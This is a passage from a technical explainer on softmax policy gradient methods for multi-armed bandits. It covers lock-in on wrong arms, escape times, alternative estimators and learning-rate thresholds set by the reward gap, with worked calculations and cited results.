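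The theorem guarantees that in almost every run, the best arm's probability eventually stays above 99%, or any other level below 100%. The step at which this begins differs from run to run, and the theorem gives no bound on how late it can be. Because the guarantee holds from any finite starting logits, it would still hold if we replaced the first million steps of a run with anything else, so it implies nothing about what happens during those steps.

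Suppose two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0.5 start with equal probability and η = 100. Half of all runs sample the wrong arm first. This gives that arm a logit lead of 50, which leaves the better arm with a probability of about 2 in 10²². At that probability, a computer drawing a billion actions per second would need about 160,000 years on average to sample the better arm once, and the probability falls further with each draw of the wrong arm. The theorem still applies to these runs, so they do eventually recover.

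It also assumes exact arithmetic. With η = 1,000, the same first sample creates a lead of 500. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability as small as e^(−500) to zero. The learner then never samples the better arm and its logits stop changing, so a lock-in that would be temporary in exact arithmetic becomes permanent.

The convergence rate in *Small steps no more* has the same limitation. The average shortfall shrinks like ln(T)/T, but only counting from some step after which the best arm always has at least half the probability. Guarantees for a run of fixed length, such as Lattimore's regret bound, require a learning rate that is small relative to the smallest gap.

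## Why leaving a wrong arm can take so long

The plain softmax gradient is certain to leave a wrong arm eventually, but this can take a very long time, and unlucky sampling is only part of the reason. Suppose the learner follows the exact gradient, so that each logit moves at every step by its expected change, ηπ(a)(r(a) − r̄). This update uses every arm's true mean reward and has no sampling noise, but the policy can still spend millions of steps with nearly all its probability on a wrong arm.

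### Two arms without noise

Let π be the probability of the better of two arms. As in the proof of recovery, the better arm's logit rises by ηπ(1 − π)Δ per step and the other logit falls by the same amount, so the better arm's log-odds grow by

2ηπ(1 − π)Δ.

Near the wrong corner this is about 2ηΔπ, so progress is proportional to the probability that the learner is trying to raise. An equivalent statement is that each step lowers 1/π by nearly 2ηΔ. If the better arm starts at a small probability π₀, the learner needs about

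1/(2ηΔπ₀)

steps to reach even odds. Treating the steps as continuous gives a more exact figure,

(1/o₀ − o₀ + 2 ln(1/o₀)) / (2ηΔ),

where o₀ = π₀/(1 − π₀) is the better arm's starting odds.

With Δ = 0.5, η = 0.1 and a 1% starting probability for the better arm, the short formula gives 1,000 steps and the longer one about 1,080. If that probability starts at one in a million, both give about ten million steps. Most of the steps come early. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% takes about 510 steps, while raising it from 10% to 50% takes about 130.

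The better arm's starting probability is roughly exp(−lead), where the lead is the incumbent's logit minus the better arm's, so every 2.3 added to the lead multiplies the wait by ten. Recovery can therefore take exponentially long even with exact gradients, as Baudry and colleagues warned. Raising η shortens the wait in proportion but also gives noise more influence over which arm wins.

The delay comes from the factor π in the softmax gradient. Under natural policy gradient (NPG) with exact gradients, the log-odds grow by ηΔ per step whatever the current policy is, so the same two starts would take about 92 and 276 steps.

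Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove a matching lower bound in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020). For any learning rate up to 1, there is a starting policy from which the shortfall in expected reward stays above 0.9Δ for at least C/(Δπ₀) steps, where C is a positive constant. They also ran the exact update on 20 random six-armed bandits with random starting policies. Some runs soon settled on the best arm, but others were still near a wrong one after 30,000 steps. Followed to the end, the slow runs took many orders of magnitude longer than the fast ones.

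### How a worse arm deepens the trap

With exact gradients, the incumbent's lead over the best arm always shrinks when there are only two arms, but it can grow when there are three. Suppose the incumbent gives a reward of 0.9 and has probability 97%, the best arm gives 1.0 and has 1%, and a third arm gives 0.1 and has 2%. The third arm lowers the policy's mean reward to 0.885, which is 0.015 below the incumbent's reward. Because the learner almost always samples the incumbent, the incumbent's logit rises by 0.97 × 0.015η, or about 0.0146η. The best arm's reward is 0.115 above the mean, but its logit rises by only 0.01 × 0.115η, or about 0.0012η. The incumbent's lead therefore grows by about 0.0134η per step. If the incumbent had the third arm's 2% as well, its lead would shrink by about 0.002η per step.

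This is self-trapping. The incumbent gains on the best arm because the policy still sometimes picks something worse than the incumbent. Write D for the incumbent's reward minus the worse arm's. Near the corner, the worse arm widens the incumbent's lead by about ηDπ(worse) per step, and the best arm narrows it by about 2ηΔπ(best). The lead therefore grows when

π(best)/π(worse) < D/(2Δ).

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) derive this threshold for three arms in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 4, so the best arm can lose probability unless it is at least four times as likely as the worst arm. The region where this can happen grows as the gap between the two best arms shrinks.

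The learner always leaves the wrong arm eventually. The best arm's logit only rises and the worst arm's only falls, so the ratio of the best arm's probability to the worst arm's grows at every step until it passes the threshold, and then stays above it.

The best arm may have become much rarer by then. While it is too rare to affect the mean reward, the incumbent's log-odds against the worse arm grow exactly twice as fast as its log-odds against the best arm, because the worse arm's logit is falling while the best arm's barely moves. Every time the worse arm's odds against the incumbent shrink by a factor of 100, the best arm's shrink by a factor of 10. Solving the update near the corner gives an approximate escape time of

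Dπ₀(worse) / (6ηΔ²π₀(best)²)

for a best arm that starts deep inside the bad region. The gap and the starting probability, which entered the two-armed formula once, are now both squared. The table uses the rewards above with η = 0.1 and starts the worse arm, where there is one, at 2%.

| Best arm's starting probability | Steps to catch the 0.9 arm, no third arm | Steps with the 0.1 arm at 2% |
|---|---|---|
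| 1% | 5,400 | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 51,000 | about 2.7 million |
| 0.01% | 500,000 | about 260 million |

These figures come from direct calculation, not from the papers.

Mei and colleagues show a run in which the policy enters the trap on its own. The rewards are again 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in that order, with η = 0.4. From starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. Swapping the first two probabilities raises this to more than 7,000 steps. Both runs start with the policy almost always picking the worst arm. The learner first raises the probability of whichever better arm it already samples more often, which in the slow run is the 0.9 arm.

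In the slow run, the exact update first raises the best arm's probability to about 3%, around step 40, as both good arms gain probability from the worst one. By step 100 the 0.9 arm has 95%. The worst arm's remaining probability then keeps pushing the best arm's probability down, to about 0.4% around step 2,000, before the best arm recovers.

With the exact update, the shortfall after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best arm ever reaches. For this run, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.05 only after about seven million steps, roughly a thousand times as long as the learner needs. With exact gradients, the learner avoids getting stuck on a wrong arm for a long time if every arm starts with the same probability. Mei and colleagues prove that the best arm's probability then never falls, so c is 1/K and the shortfall is at most 5K²/t.

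### Why an even start fails with many states

Starting with all actions equally likely no longer protects a learner that makes a sequence of choices, because the value of an early choice depends on how well the learner makes the later ones. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, build a problem that exploits this dependence. Each state has at most three actions, all equally likely at first, the learner is equally likely to start in any state, and the gradients are exact.

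The main part of the problem is a chain of states. In each state, the learner can take an immediate reward of about 0.5 and stop, or get nothing now and move down the chain. A third action gives about 0.5 and, with a small probability, skips ahead. At the bottom, one action gives about 1 and the other about −1. The best policy always goes down the chain and collects a reward of nearly 1.

At the start, the learner chooses evenly at the bottom, so arriving there is worth about zero. Going down the chain therefore looks worse than taking 0.5, and the gradient lowers its probability, which is correct for the current policy. Going down becomes the better choice only after the learner has improved its choices further down, and by then the probability of going down is very small in the states above. Those states have to raise it from near zero, and while they do, it keeps falling in the states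 above them.

The delays compound. The bottom states alone take at least about |S|/η steps, where |S| is the number of states, because the problem includes a very large number of copies of them and each copy gets a tiny share of the visits. From there on, each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places below it. If the first state takes T steps, then after ten such jumps the time is about T^58. The theorem states the resulting lower bound as

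(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and γ is the discount factor, which weights a reward k steps ahead by γ^k.

This is an extreme worst case. The theorem needs γ above 0.96 and at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)⁶ states, which at γ = 0.96 is 244 million times that constant. Li and colleagues leave the constants unspecified. But a learner can give up on the first step of a good plan because it is still bad at the second, and this mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers.

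With exact gradients, the number of steps NPG needs does not grow with the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why NPG's descendants, PPO and TRPO, work better in practice. But an NPG learner that samples its actions also risks permanent lock-in.

### Replacing the softmax

An entropy bonus of strength τ makes the exact update converge exponentially fast, but to a policy proportional to exp(r(a)/τ) instead of one that always picks the best arm. Other remedies keep the original objective and change how the learner optimizes it.

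*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* replaces the softmax with the escort transform, which gives each arm the probability

π(a) = |θ(a)|^p / Σ_c |θ(c)|^p

for some p of at least 1. In the gradient, the factor π(a) becomes π(a)^(1 − 1/p), along with a term for the overall size of θ. For a rare arm this is a large change. With p = 2 and a probability of one in a million, the factor is one in a thousand. Small values of p weaken the dependence on the current policy, and large values bring the softmax behaviour back.

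The paper also scales the learning rate with the squared size of θ. With the scaling that it uses in continuous time, the logarithm of |θ(a)|^p changes at the rate

π(a)^(1 − 2/p) × (r(a) − r̄).

At p = 2 the probability drops out, and the best arm gains on any other arm at a constant rate equal to the difference between their rewards. Worse arms can no longer widen the incumbent's lead, because their effect through r̄ is the same for every arm. The policy moves exactly as it does under NPG in continuous time, which fits an experiment in the paper where the two methods behaved much alike.

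For p of 2 or more, the shortfall after t steps is guaranteed to be at most 9K^(1/p)/(c^(2 − 2/p) t), so a smaller p makes the bound depend less on how rare the best arm is but more on the number of arms. In the experiments with exact gradients, p = 2 quickly found the best arm in bandits with 10, 50 and 100 arms. It also avoided the plateaus of the softmax in a four-room environment with one goal worth 1.0 and four worth 0.7.

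Most of this evidence leaves out sampling. If the learner samples its actions, the escort transform with p = 2 and the scaled learning rate has the same weakness as NPG. When rewards are positive, there is no baseline, and the learner keeps sampling one wrong arm, each sample with the theorem's step size shrinks every other arm's parameter by a fixed fraction, r(wrong)/(9√K). The other arms' probabilities therefore fall exponentially, and by the infinite-product test the learner can sample the wrong arm forever. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* also tests noisy gradients on images of handwritten digits, where the escort transform with p = 4 again avoided plateaus. But the noise came from training on small batches of images, and the learner got the best action directly from the correct label.

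### Moving only the sampled arm

Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, keep the softmax and change the sampled update. Their alternate estimator moves only the sampled arm's logit, by

η(R − b),

and leaves the others alone. The usual update multiplies this step by 1 − π(A), which is almost zero when the sampled arm is the incumbent.

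If the baseline b equals the policy's mean reward r̄, both updates average ηπ(a)(r(a) − r̄). With exact gradients, the alternate estimator would therefore be just as slow, so any advantage must come from noise or an inaccurate baseline.

Noise helps because the incumbent's logit now takes full-sized random steps even near the corner, and it wanders until the learner starts picking other arms again. If the better arm's probability starts at one in a million, η = 0.1 and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, this random walk makes the two arms equally likely within about 42,000 steps in half of all runs. The exact gradient needs about ten million steps when the gap is 0.5. The noise is just as strong at the correct corner. Garg and colleagues consider it harmless there because the gradient pulls the policy back as soon as it moves away, but that pull is very weak close to the corner,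 and with a constant learning rate the policy can wander off again.

An optimistic baseline, one above every arm's reward, works faster. Suppose the incumbent gives 0.5, the better arm gives 1 and starts with a probability of one in a million, b = 1.5 and η = 0.1. Each sample of the incumbent then lowers its logit by 0.1, so the two arms become equally likely after about 138 samples. The usual update would initially lower it by about 0.0000001 per sample. However, the average update with this baseline leads to a mixture in which each arm's probability is proportional to 1/(b − r(a)), here two thirds on the better arm and one third on the incumbent. For the policy to settle on the better arm, the baseline has to come down to the policy's mean reward, which a learned baseline does as rewards come in. If it comes down too early, the policy stops moving away from the incumbent before it reaches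 the better arm.

When the baseline is too low, the mixture instead repels the policy (Theorem 1 of the paper). A learner that samples its actions can then lock in permanently, as it can under NPG with a low baseline.

Garg and colleagues report that their estimator matched or beat the usual one on bandits and on larger reinforcement-learning tasks, particularly when the policy started near a wrong corner or the rewards changed during training. They also report that averaging over large batches removes much of the useful noise, but that the effect of an optimistic baseline does not depend on batch size.

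### Filtering out the harmful arms

The bad region exists because arms worse than the incumbent raise the incumbent's logit. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study an update that suppresses their contribution, the Delightful Policy Gradient, which Osband had introduced earlier the same year. It gives every arm's term in the gradient a weight between 0 and 1,

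w(a) = σ((r(a) − r̄) × (−ln π(a)) / τ),

where σ is the logistic function and τ is a temperature. The factor −ln π(a), called surprisal, is large for rare arms. A rare arm that is better than average gets a weight near 1, and a rare arm that is worse than average gets a weight near 0. As τ goes to zero, the weight becomes a switch that keeps only the arms with above-average rewards.

In the three-armed example with the incumbent at 97%, the switch has the following effect on the logits.

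| Arm | Reward minus policy mean | Plain change in logit | Change with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| best (1%) | +0.115 | +0.0012η | +0.0010η |
| incumbent (97%) | +0.015 | +0.0146η | −0.0007η |
| worse (2%) | −0.785 | −0.0157η | −0.0003η |

In the plain update, the downward pushes from sampling good arms cancel the upward pushes from sampling bad ones. The switch removes the bad arm's term, which leaves a downward push on each arm in proportion to its probability, so almost all of it falls on the incumbent. Arms whose reward is between the incumbent's and the best arm's also push the incumbent down. Mei and Osband call these arms allies.

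Surprisal matters when τ is above zero. In the example at τ = 1, the worse arm gets a weight of about 4% and the best arm about 63%. The worse arm's weight goes to zero as the arm gets rarer. If the weight depended only on the reward difference, it would level off at a positive value, and the worse arm's push would stay proportional to its probability.

For the switch, Mei and Osband prove that a policy close to a wrong corner either draws level with the incumbent or leaves the neighbourhood of the corner within a time of

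(4K/(Δε₀)) × ln(π₀(incumbent)/π₀(best)),

in continuous time with a learning rate of 1. Here ε₀ is the combined starting probability of all the arms except the incumbent, and Δ is the best arm's lead over the incumbent in reward. The paper describes this as replacing a potentially exponential wait with a logarithmic one. But the theorem requires the best arm to hold at least a fraction 1/K of ε₀, so 1/ε₀ is itself large whenever the best arm is rare. With two arms, ε₀ is simply π₀, and the switch even slows the growth of the log-odds a little, from 2ηΔπ(1 − π) to 2ηΔπ(1 − π)². For a better arm at 1% and Δ = 0.5, the bound is about 7,350, while the plain gradient takes about 108.

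The switch largely removes the extra delay from self-trapping. When the best arm starts at 0.1% probability and the 0.1 arm at 2%, as in the second row of the earlier table, the switch needs about 85,000 steps, against about 2.7 million for the plain gradient and 51,000 without a third arm. The bad region shrinks but still has positive size, although the paper gives it "measure zero". Under the paper's own condition, the region is a thin strip where the best arm's probability is below a constant times the square of the worse arms' probabilities. For these rewards the strip is roughly π(best) < 4π(worse)², and the 0.1% start lies inside it.

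A simulation in the paper shows the same gain. With rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, the plain gradient's escape time grew faster than 1/Δ as the gap Δ shrank from 0.5 to 0.01, while the delightful version's grew nearly in proportion to 1/Δ. The squared gap in the escape-time formula is enough to explain the plain gradient's curve in this three-armed bandit. The paper calls that curve consistent with the exponential bound of Li and colleagues, but the bound concerns long chains of states.

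These results assume that every arm in every state has its own logit. Mei and Osband give an example with shared parameters in which the filter does permanent damage. The learner is in one of two states with equal probability, and a single parameter sets the probability p of a risky action in both. The risky action gives a reward of 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the safe action always gives 0. The expected reward is −45p, so the best choice is p = 0, and the plain gradient converges to it.

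The filter acts on each state separately. In the first state, the risky action is better than average, and the filter keeps the full push to raise p. In the second, the risky action is much worse than average, and the filter removes the large push to lower p that comes from sampling it. This leaves only the weaker push from sampling the safe action, which fades as p gets small. The upward and downward pushes balance at p = 1/11, where the learner loses about 4.1 per step forever. With a temperature of 1 instead of the switch, they balance at about p = 0.116 and the loss is about 5.2. The plain gradient would be slow in a trap, but here it reaches the optimum, while the faster filtered method never does.

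Shared parameters don't always cause this failure. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Mei and Osband first trained a small neural network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it on reward for another 10,000 steps. Averaged over 100 runs per setting, the delightful version ended with about the same error however long the pretraining lasted, while the plain gradient's error rose with longer pretraining. The reward was 1 for the right digit and 0 for any other, so no single mistake could outweigh ten successes as the −100 does in the example.

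## How the learning rate lets noise pick the winner

With exact gradients and equal starting probabilities, the best arm never loses probability. But when a learner samples its actions, a few lucky or unlucky rewards can put a wrong arm ahead, and the learning rate η determines how far ahead. The four-armed simulation in *Small steps no more* (mean rewards 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1) shows how large this effect can be.

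| η | Runs still near a wrong arm after a million steps | Typical shortfall of the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 0 of 10 | 10⁻⁶ or less |
| 100 | 1 of 10 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |

A larger learning rate brought the successful runs much closer to the optimum but left more runs stuck. According to the paper, it remains unclear why larger rates lead to longer plateaus. The size of a single update explains much of the effect.

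### A single decisive pull

If all the arms start with equal logits, pulling one and receiving the reward R puts its logit ηR ahead of each of the others. For the learner to pull almost nothing but that arm for a million steps, the lead has to be about ln(3,000,000), or 15. At η = 1,000, a reward of 0.015 is enough, and the arm with mean reward 0.05 gives at least that much on 64% of its pulls. At η = 100, the reward has to be at least 0.15, which this arm gives on 16% of its pulls. At η = 10, it has to be at least 1.5, which practically never happens, so the learner sees many rewards before it commits to an arm.

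At the largest learning rates, almost any positive reward commits the learner to the sampled arm, and almost any negative reward nearly rules that arm out. The four arms give positive rewards on about 98%, 69%, 16% and 0% of their pulls. A calculation over the possible orders of pulls with these percentages shows the best arm winning about 60% of runs, so about 40% should get stuck, which is compatible with three in ten.

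Baudry and colleagues prove that one bad draw can be enough to cause lock-in even at much lower learning rates. In their example, the best arm pays +1 or −1 with a mean of 0.5, and the other arms always pay 0. The first pull of the best arm pays −1 a quarter of the time, which cuts the probability of choosing that arm to at most e^(−η). With two arms and a run of a million steps, η = 14.5 already gives an average regret of at least 62,500, an eighth of the regret from never pulling the best arm.

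### How a streak stretches

Reward noise is not necessary for this. With two arms and no baseline, a streak on a wrong arm that always pays r > 0 raises the inverse of the better arm's probability by about 2ηr per step. If that probability starts at a small value u, adding up the chances of leaving the streak gives

P(better arm not sampled in T steps) ≈ (1 + 2ηrTu)^(−1/(2ηr)).

For long streaks this falls like T^(−1/(2ηr)). The formula and the figures below come from direct calculation, not from the papers, and assume that the incumbent starts at 99%. The column for ηr = 0.5 continues the earlier two-armed example.

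| Steps | Still only the incumbent, ηr = 0.5 | Still only the incumbent, ηr = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 32% |

With ηr = 0.5, the number of steps must about double for the number of unbroken streaks to halve, and with ηr = 5 it must grow about a thousandfold. By the infinite-product test, every streak still ends eventually, but with an exponent of 0.1 the decay is so slow that this limit hardly matters in any real run.

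At the higher learning rate, a learner can lock in to the wrong arm even when both arms start out equally likely. With ηr = 5, the first pull of the wrong arm raises its probability from 50% to 99.3%, and about one run in six then samples only that arm for a million steps. With ηr = 0.5, fewer than one run in a million does.

Each of these runs loses Δ per step, so once ηr exceeds 0.5, the average regret grows at least like T^(1 − 1/(2ηr)) rather than logarithmically in T. This happens even though almost every run still converges to the best arm.

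### Two arms and the threshold at the gap

Reward noise lowers the safe learning rate further. Take two arms whose rewards have an average square of 1, such as rewards of +1 or −1, and let π be the better arm's probability. Its log-odds rise by 2ηΔπ(1 − π) per step on average, and the variance of each step is 4η²π(1 − π). Because both contain the factor π(1 − π), the log-odds behave like a random walk with a constant upward drift, which merely runs slower near the corners. A walk that rises by m per step on average, with variance v, has a chance of about e^(−2mL/v) of ever falling L below its start. Here that chance is

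e^(−LΔ/η).

For a run to go T steps without choosing the better arm, that arm's log-odds have to fall by about ln T, which brings its probability near 1/T. The share of such runs is therefore about T^(−Δ/η), and they add about ΔT^(1 − Δ/η) to the average regret. As T grows, this contribution shrinks if η is below Δ and grows as a power of T if η is above Δ.

Baudry and colleagues prove that the threshold really is there. For rewards between −1 and 1 and an even start, the regret of the plain softmax gradient is at most

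ln(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η) + Δ/(2η(Δ − ηC))

whenever ηC < Δ, where C is close to 1 for small η and never above e^(2η).

The proof splits the loss per step, Δ(1 − π), using 1 − π = π(1 − π) + (1 − π)². The first part is proportional to the average rise in the better arm's logit, which can grow by only about half of ln T in T steps. This gives the first term of the bound. For the second part, the proof uses the odds against the better arm, which fall on average by at least 2η(1 − π)²(Δ − ηC) per step. Since the odds start at 1 and cannot go below 0, the sum of (1 − π)² over the whole run has a fixed limit. Only this second term, which measures the runs that fail, needs η to be small; the first holds for any learning rate.

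On the other side of the threshold, Baudry and colleagues construct a bandit in which the best arm pays +1 or −1 with mean Δ and the other arm always pays 0. If η exceeds

λ = ½ ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)),

regret grows at least like T^(1 − λ/η), apart from logarithmic factors and an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. The unlucky runs behind this bound begin with a few rewards of −1 from the best arm, followed by a stretch of pulls, of the order of ln T, in which the arm averages −Δ instead of Δ. For Δ = 0.1, the upper bound covers learning rates up to about 0.094 and the lower bound covers those above 0.1003, so very little remains undecided.

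They also ran 10,000 simulations of this kind at each of four learning rates, with Δ = 0.1 and a second arm that gave a reward of +1 or −1 with mean 0. The table shows the percentage of runs that lost more than a learner choosing at random would have. The last column shows how much the failure rate should shrink each time the run length doubles, according to the random-walk calculation.

| η | T = 5,000 | T = 10,000 | T = 20,000 | Predicted factor per doubling |
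|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.25 |
| Δ | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 2Δ | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 0.71 |
| 5Δ | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 0.87 |

The agreement is close at every learning rate. If the trend in the last row continues, the failure rate at η = 5Δ would reach 1% only after about 18 billion steps.

The regret of individual runs falls into two groups. Successful runs have regret proportional to ln T/η, so their regret at η = 5Δ is about a tenth of that at η = Δ/2. Failed runs lose about Δ on nearly every step. Few runs have regret near the average, so the average describes single runs poorly.

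The threshold also depends on the size of the rewards. Baudry and colleagues show that if every moment of the rewards from the second upward is at most s², the condition relaxes to about η < Δ/s². This is one reason η = 1 caused no trouble in the four-armed simulation, where even the worst arm's average squared reward was only 0.17.

### More arms need smaller steps

Baudry and colleagues prove that with K arms, η must also shrink in proportion to 1/K. Their argument starts from an easy bandit, in which the best arm always gives reward 0 and every other arm always gives −Δ. The plain softmax gradient has regret of about ln T/η here for any number of arms, so a large enough η makes the regret arbitrarily small.

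Classical bandit theory says that an algorithm with low regret on every bandit has to keep checking each wrong arm, in case the arm is better than it looks. For a small gap, this checking adds at least about ½(K − 1) ln T to the regret on this bandit. A learner with η above roughly 2/(K − 1) has less regret than that, so there must be some other bandit on which its regret grows as a power of T. With ten arms, this threshold for η is about 0.22.

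The number of arms matters because the change in the best arm's logit depends on the combined probability of the other arms. One rival with 10% probability has the same effect as a hundred rivals with 0.1% each, so the learner becomes confident at the same speed in both cases, although a hundred rivals need far more checking. An algorithm such as the upper confidence bound method explores each arm separately and doesn't have this problem.

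Upper bounds are harder to prove for more than two arms, because the best arm's lead over a rival can fall on average. When all wrong arms have the same gap, Baudry and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for ηC < 2Δ/(K + 2). They conjecture that the general limit is near 2Δ/K. Jia and Ouyang's threshold for their continuous-time learner also scales as 1/K.

A simulation with ten arms fits the conjecture. The best arm gave a reward of +1 or −1 with a mean of 0.1, the second always gave 0 and the other eight always gave −1. Of the learning rates 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, only 0.01 and 0.02 gave logarithmic average regret over 20,000 steps, and neither exceeds 2Δ/K, which is 0.02 here. At 0.5, about 30% of runs failed, twice the share in the two-armed simulation with the same learning rate and gap.

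### How two good arms separate

That bandit has two good arms and many bad ones: the best arm has a mean reward of 1, the second has 1 − Δ for a small Δ, and the bad arms all have 0. Every arm starts with the same probability. The learner can fail on this bandit even when its learning rate is far below Δ. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, explains why using a continuous-time approximation of the learner like the one Jia and Ouyang use.

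At first the bad arms have nearly all the probability, so the policy's mean reward is close to 0 and both good arms earn well above it. A good arm's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the more likely of the two rises faster. Let Z be the best arm's logit lead over the second-best arm, and let s be the total rise in the two good arms' logits, ignoring noise and the small gap between their mean rewards. Each unit of s is split between the two arms in proportion to their probabilities, so it changes Z by the difference between their shares, which is tanh(Z/2), or about Z/2 when Z is small. A small lead therefore grows like e^(s/2).

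Two other things feed into Z while this happens. The reward gap adds about Δ/2 per unit of s. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds random pushes with variance η per unit of s. The growth then amplifies each early contribution by about e^(s/2), whether it came from the gap or from noise. While Z is small, it has

- an average of about Δ(e^(s/2) − 1), and
- a standard deviation of about √(η(e^s − 1)).

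As s increases, the ratio of the average to the standard deviation levels off at Δ/√η. Further learning in this phase does not help the better arm, because it magnifies the noise as much as the signal. (The sketch in Lattimore's paper has twice this average. It rounds the gap's contribution up, which is harmless in a proof that the wrong arm can win.)

The chance that the second-best arm is ahead is then the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −Δ/√η. The table gives that chance for Δ = 0.1 with many bad arms.

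| η | η/Δ² | Chance that the wrong good arm is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.08% |

A learning rate of η = 0.05 is well below the threshold of 0.1 for two arms, but when many bad arms are added, the same rate puts the wrong arm ahead in a third of runs.

The lead reaches about 1 when s is near ln(1/η). After that, the leader gets almost all further gains, so its logit keeps rising with s while the other good arm's logit stays near its starting value. By the time the bad arms have little probability left, the learner is in effect playing a two-armed bandit in which one good arm has nearly all the probability. If that is the wrong arm, the learner faces the long wait described in the previous section.

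Lattimore proves that in this bandit the average regret is at least a constant fraction of ΔT when η is above a constant times Δ² and below a constant divided by K. The theorem needs at least on the order of ln(T/Δ) arms. Since the logits always sum to zero, the bad arms' logits must fall by as much in total as the good arms' logits rise. With many bad arms, each logit falls only a little, so together these arms keep lowering the policy's mean reward long enough to determine which arm wins. Discrete-time simulations with Δ = 0.002, at six learning rates and with 40 runs each, show the same separation. Lattimore believes that three arms are too few for the lower bound to hold, and repeating the simulations with three arms supports this.

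The condition on the number of arms, K, also limits the theorem to runs no longer than a bound that grows exponentially with K. The lock-in the theorem describes is temporary, as it must be for the plain softmax gradient.

The diffusion approximation leaves out the noise from randomly choosing arms. In a real bandit with rewards near 1 and no baseline, every pull of a good arm raises its logit by about η, so the good arm that happens to be pulled more often gains a higher logit even if rewards are noiseless. This effect resembles a Pólya urn and adds about as much variance to Z as reward noise with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the policy's mean reward hardly helps at this stage, because that mean is still close to 0.

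### Rates that keep the best arm in the race

The same analysis shows what a safe learning rate has to do. If the best arm's logit never falls far behind a rival's, the bad arms have no deficit to amplify. For rewards with means between 0 and 1 and unit noise, Lattimore proves that

η ≤ Δ²/(8 ln(2T²))

is enough in continuous time. With high probability the best arm then stays within Δ/2 of every rival's logit throughout the run, and regret is at most of the order of K ln K ln T/η.

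A companion paper, Lattimore's Lyapunov analysis, carries the result over to the ordinary step-by-step algorithm. For rewards between 0 and 1, it proves the same order of regret for

η ≤ Δ²/(120Δ_max ln(KT)),

where Δ_max is the gap between the best arm and the worst. Several arms may tie for best, in which case Δ is the gap to the best of the others.

The square of Δ comes from comparing the deficit that the reward gap can close with the deficit that noise can create. When the best arm's logit is slightly behind a rival's, the bad arms widen the deficit at a rate proportional to the deficit times the policy's current regret, which can be as large as Δ_max. The reward gap narrows it at a rate proportional to Δ, so the deficit shrinks as long as it is below about Δ/Δ_max. Noise can create deficits of up to about η ln T/Δ before the upward drift takes over. Noise-created deficits stay below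 that limit if η is at most of order Δ²/(Δ_max ln T).

The proof then has to show that a well-behaved run has low regret. A direct argument gives a regret bound of K² ln T/η. Lattimore reduces the factor K² to K ln K by using the fact that 1/π(best), roughly the number of arms still in contention, falls as the best arm's logit rises.

The constants make the result hard to use directly. With ten arms, Δ = 0.1, Δ_max = 1 and a million steps, the formula allows a learning rate of about 0.000005. At that rate, the best arm's logit would rise by only about one half over the whole run, and the regret bound would exceed the worst possible regret.

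These results are compatible with those of Baudry and colleagues, although the conditions on η look quite different. If all wrong arms have the same gap, Δ_max equals Δ and the condition becomes linear in Δ, η ≤ Δ/(120 ln(KT)). In that case, the condition from Baudry and colleagues has no logarithm but includes a factor of 1/K. Their regret bound is better for very long runs, and Lattimore's is better when K is large compared with ln T.

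Lattimore's condition doesn't require η to shrink like 1/K, so with very many arms it can permit a learning rate for which Baudry and colleagues prove that some bandit has polynomial regret. Lattimore points out that their lower bound holds for a fixed η as the run length goes to infinity. In Lattimore's result, η gets smaller as the run gets longer, so for any fixed K it eventually drops below the 1/K limit.

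The conjectured learning-rate limit of 2Δ/K also concerns only asymptotic regret. For K = 100 and Δ = 0.002, it is 0.00004, or ten times Δ². At that ratio, noise puts the worse of the two good arms ahead in about 38% of runs if the other 98 arms are bad enough. Regret could still become logarithmic eventually, but the constant would include the time those runs need to recover. For a run of realistic length, the relevant limit may be nearer to Δ².

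It is an open question whether Lattimore's condition needs the factor ln T. The square of Δ is necessary in continuous time because of the bandit with two good arms, and it would be surprising if the step-by-step algorithm did not need it too.

### Choosing a rate without knowing the gap

All these thresholds depend on the reward gap Δ, which the learner does not know. Knowing the gap can reduce regret. Lattimore shows that in the two-armed bandit with unit noise, setting η just below Δ gives regret of about ln T/(2Δ), a quarter of the classical minimum for algorithms that must work for any gap.

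Overestimating the gap Δ when setting η does more harm than underestimating it. In the two-armed simulations, halving η from Δ to Δ/2 roughly doubles the regret of a successful run, while raising it to 5Δ makes about one run in six fail at 20,000 steps. A rough estimate of the smallest gap worth detecting is therefore a sensible upper limit for η, and with many arms η should be well below it.

If there is no estimate at all, the length of the run can set the rate. For two arms, Baudry and colleagues recommend

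η = √(ln T/T),

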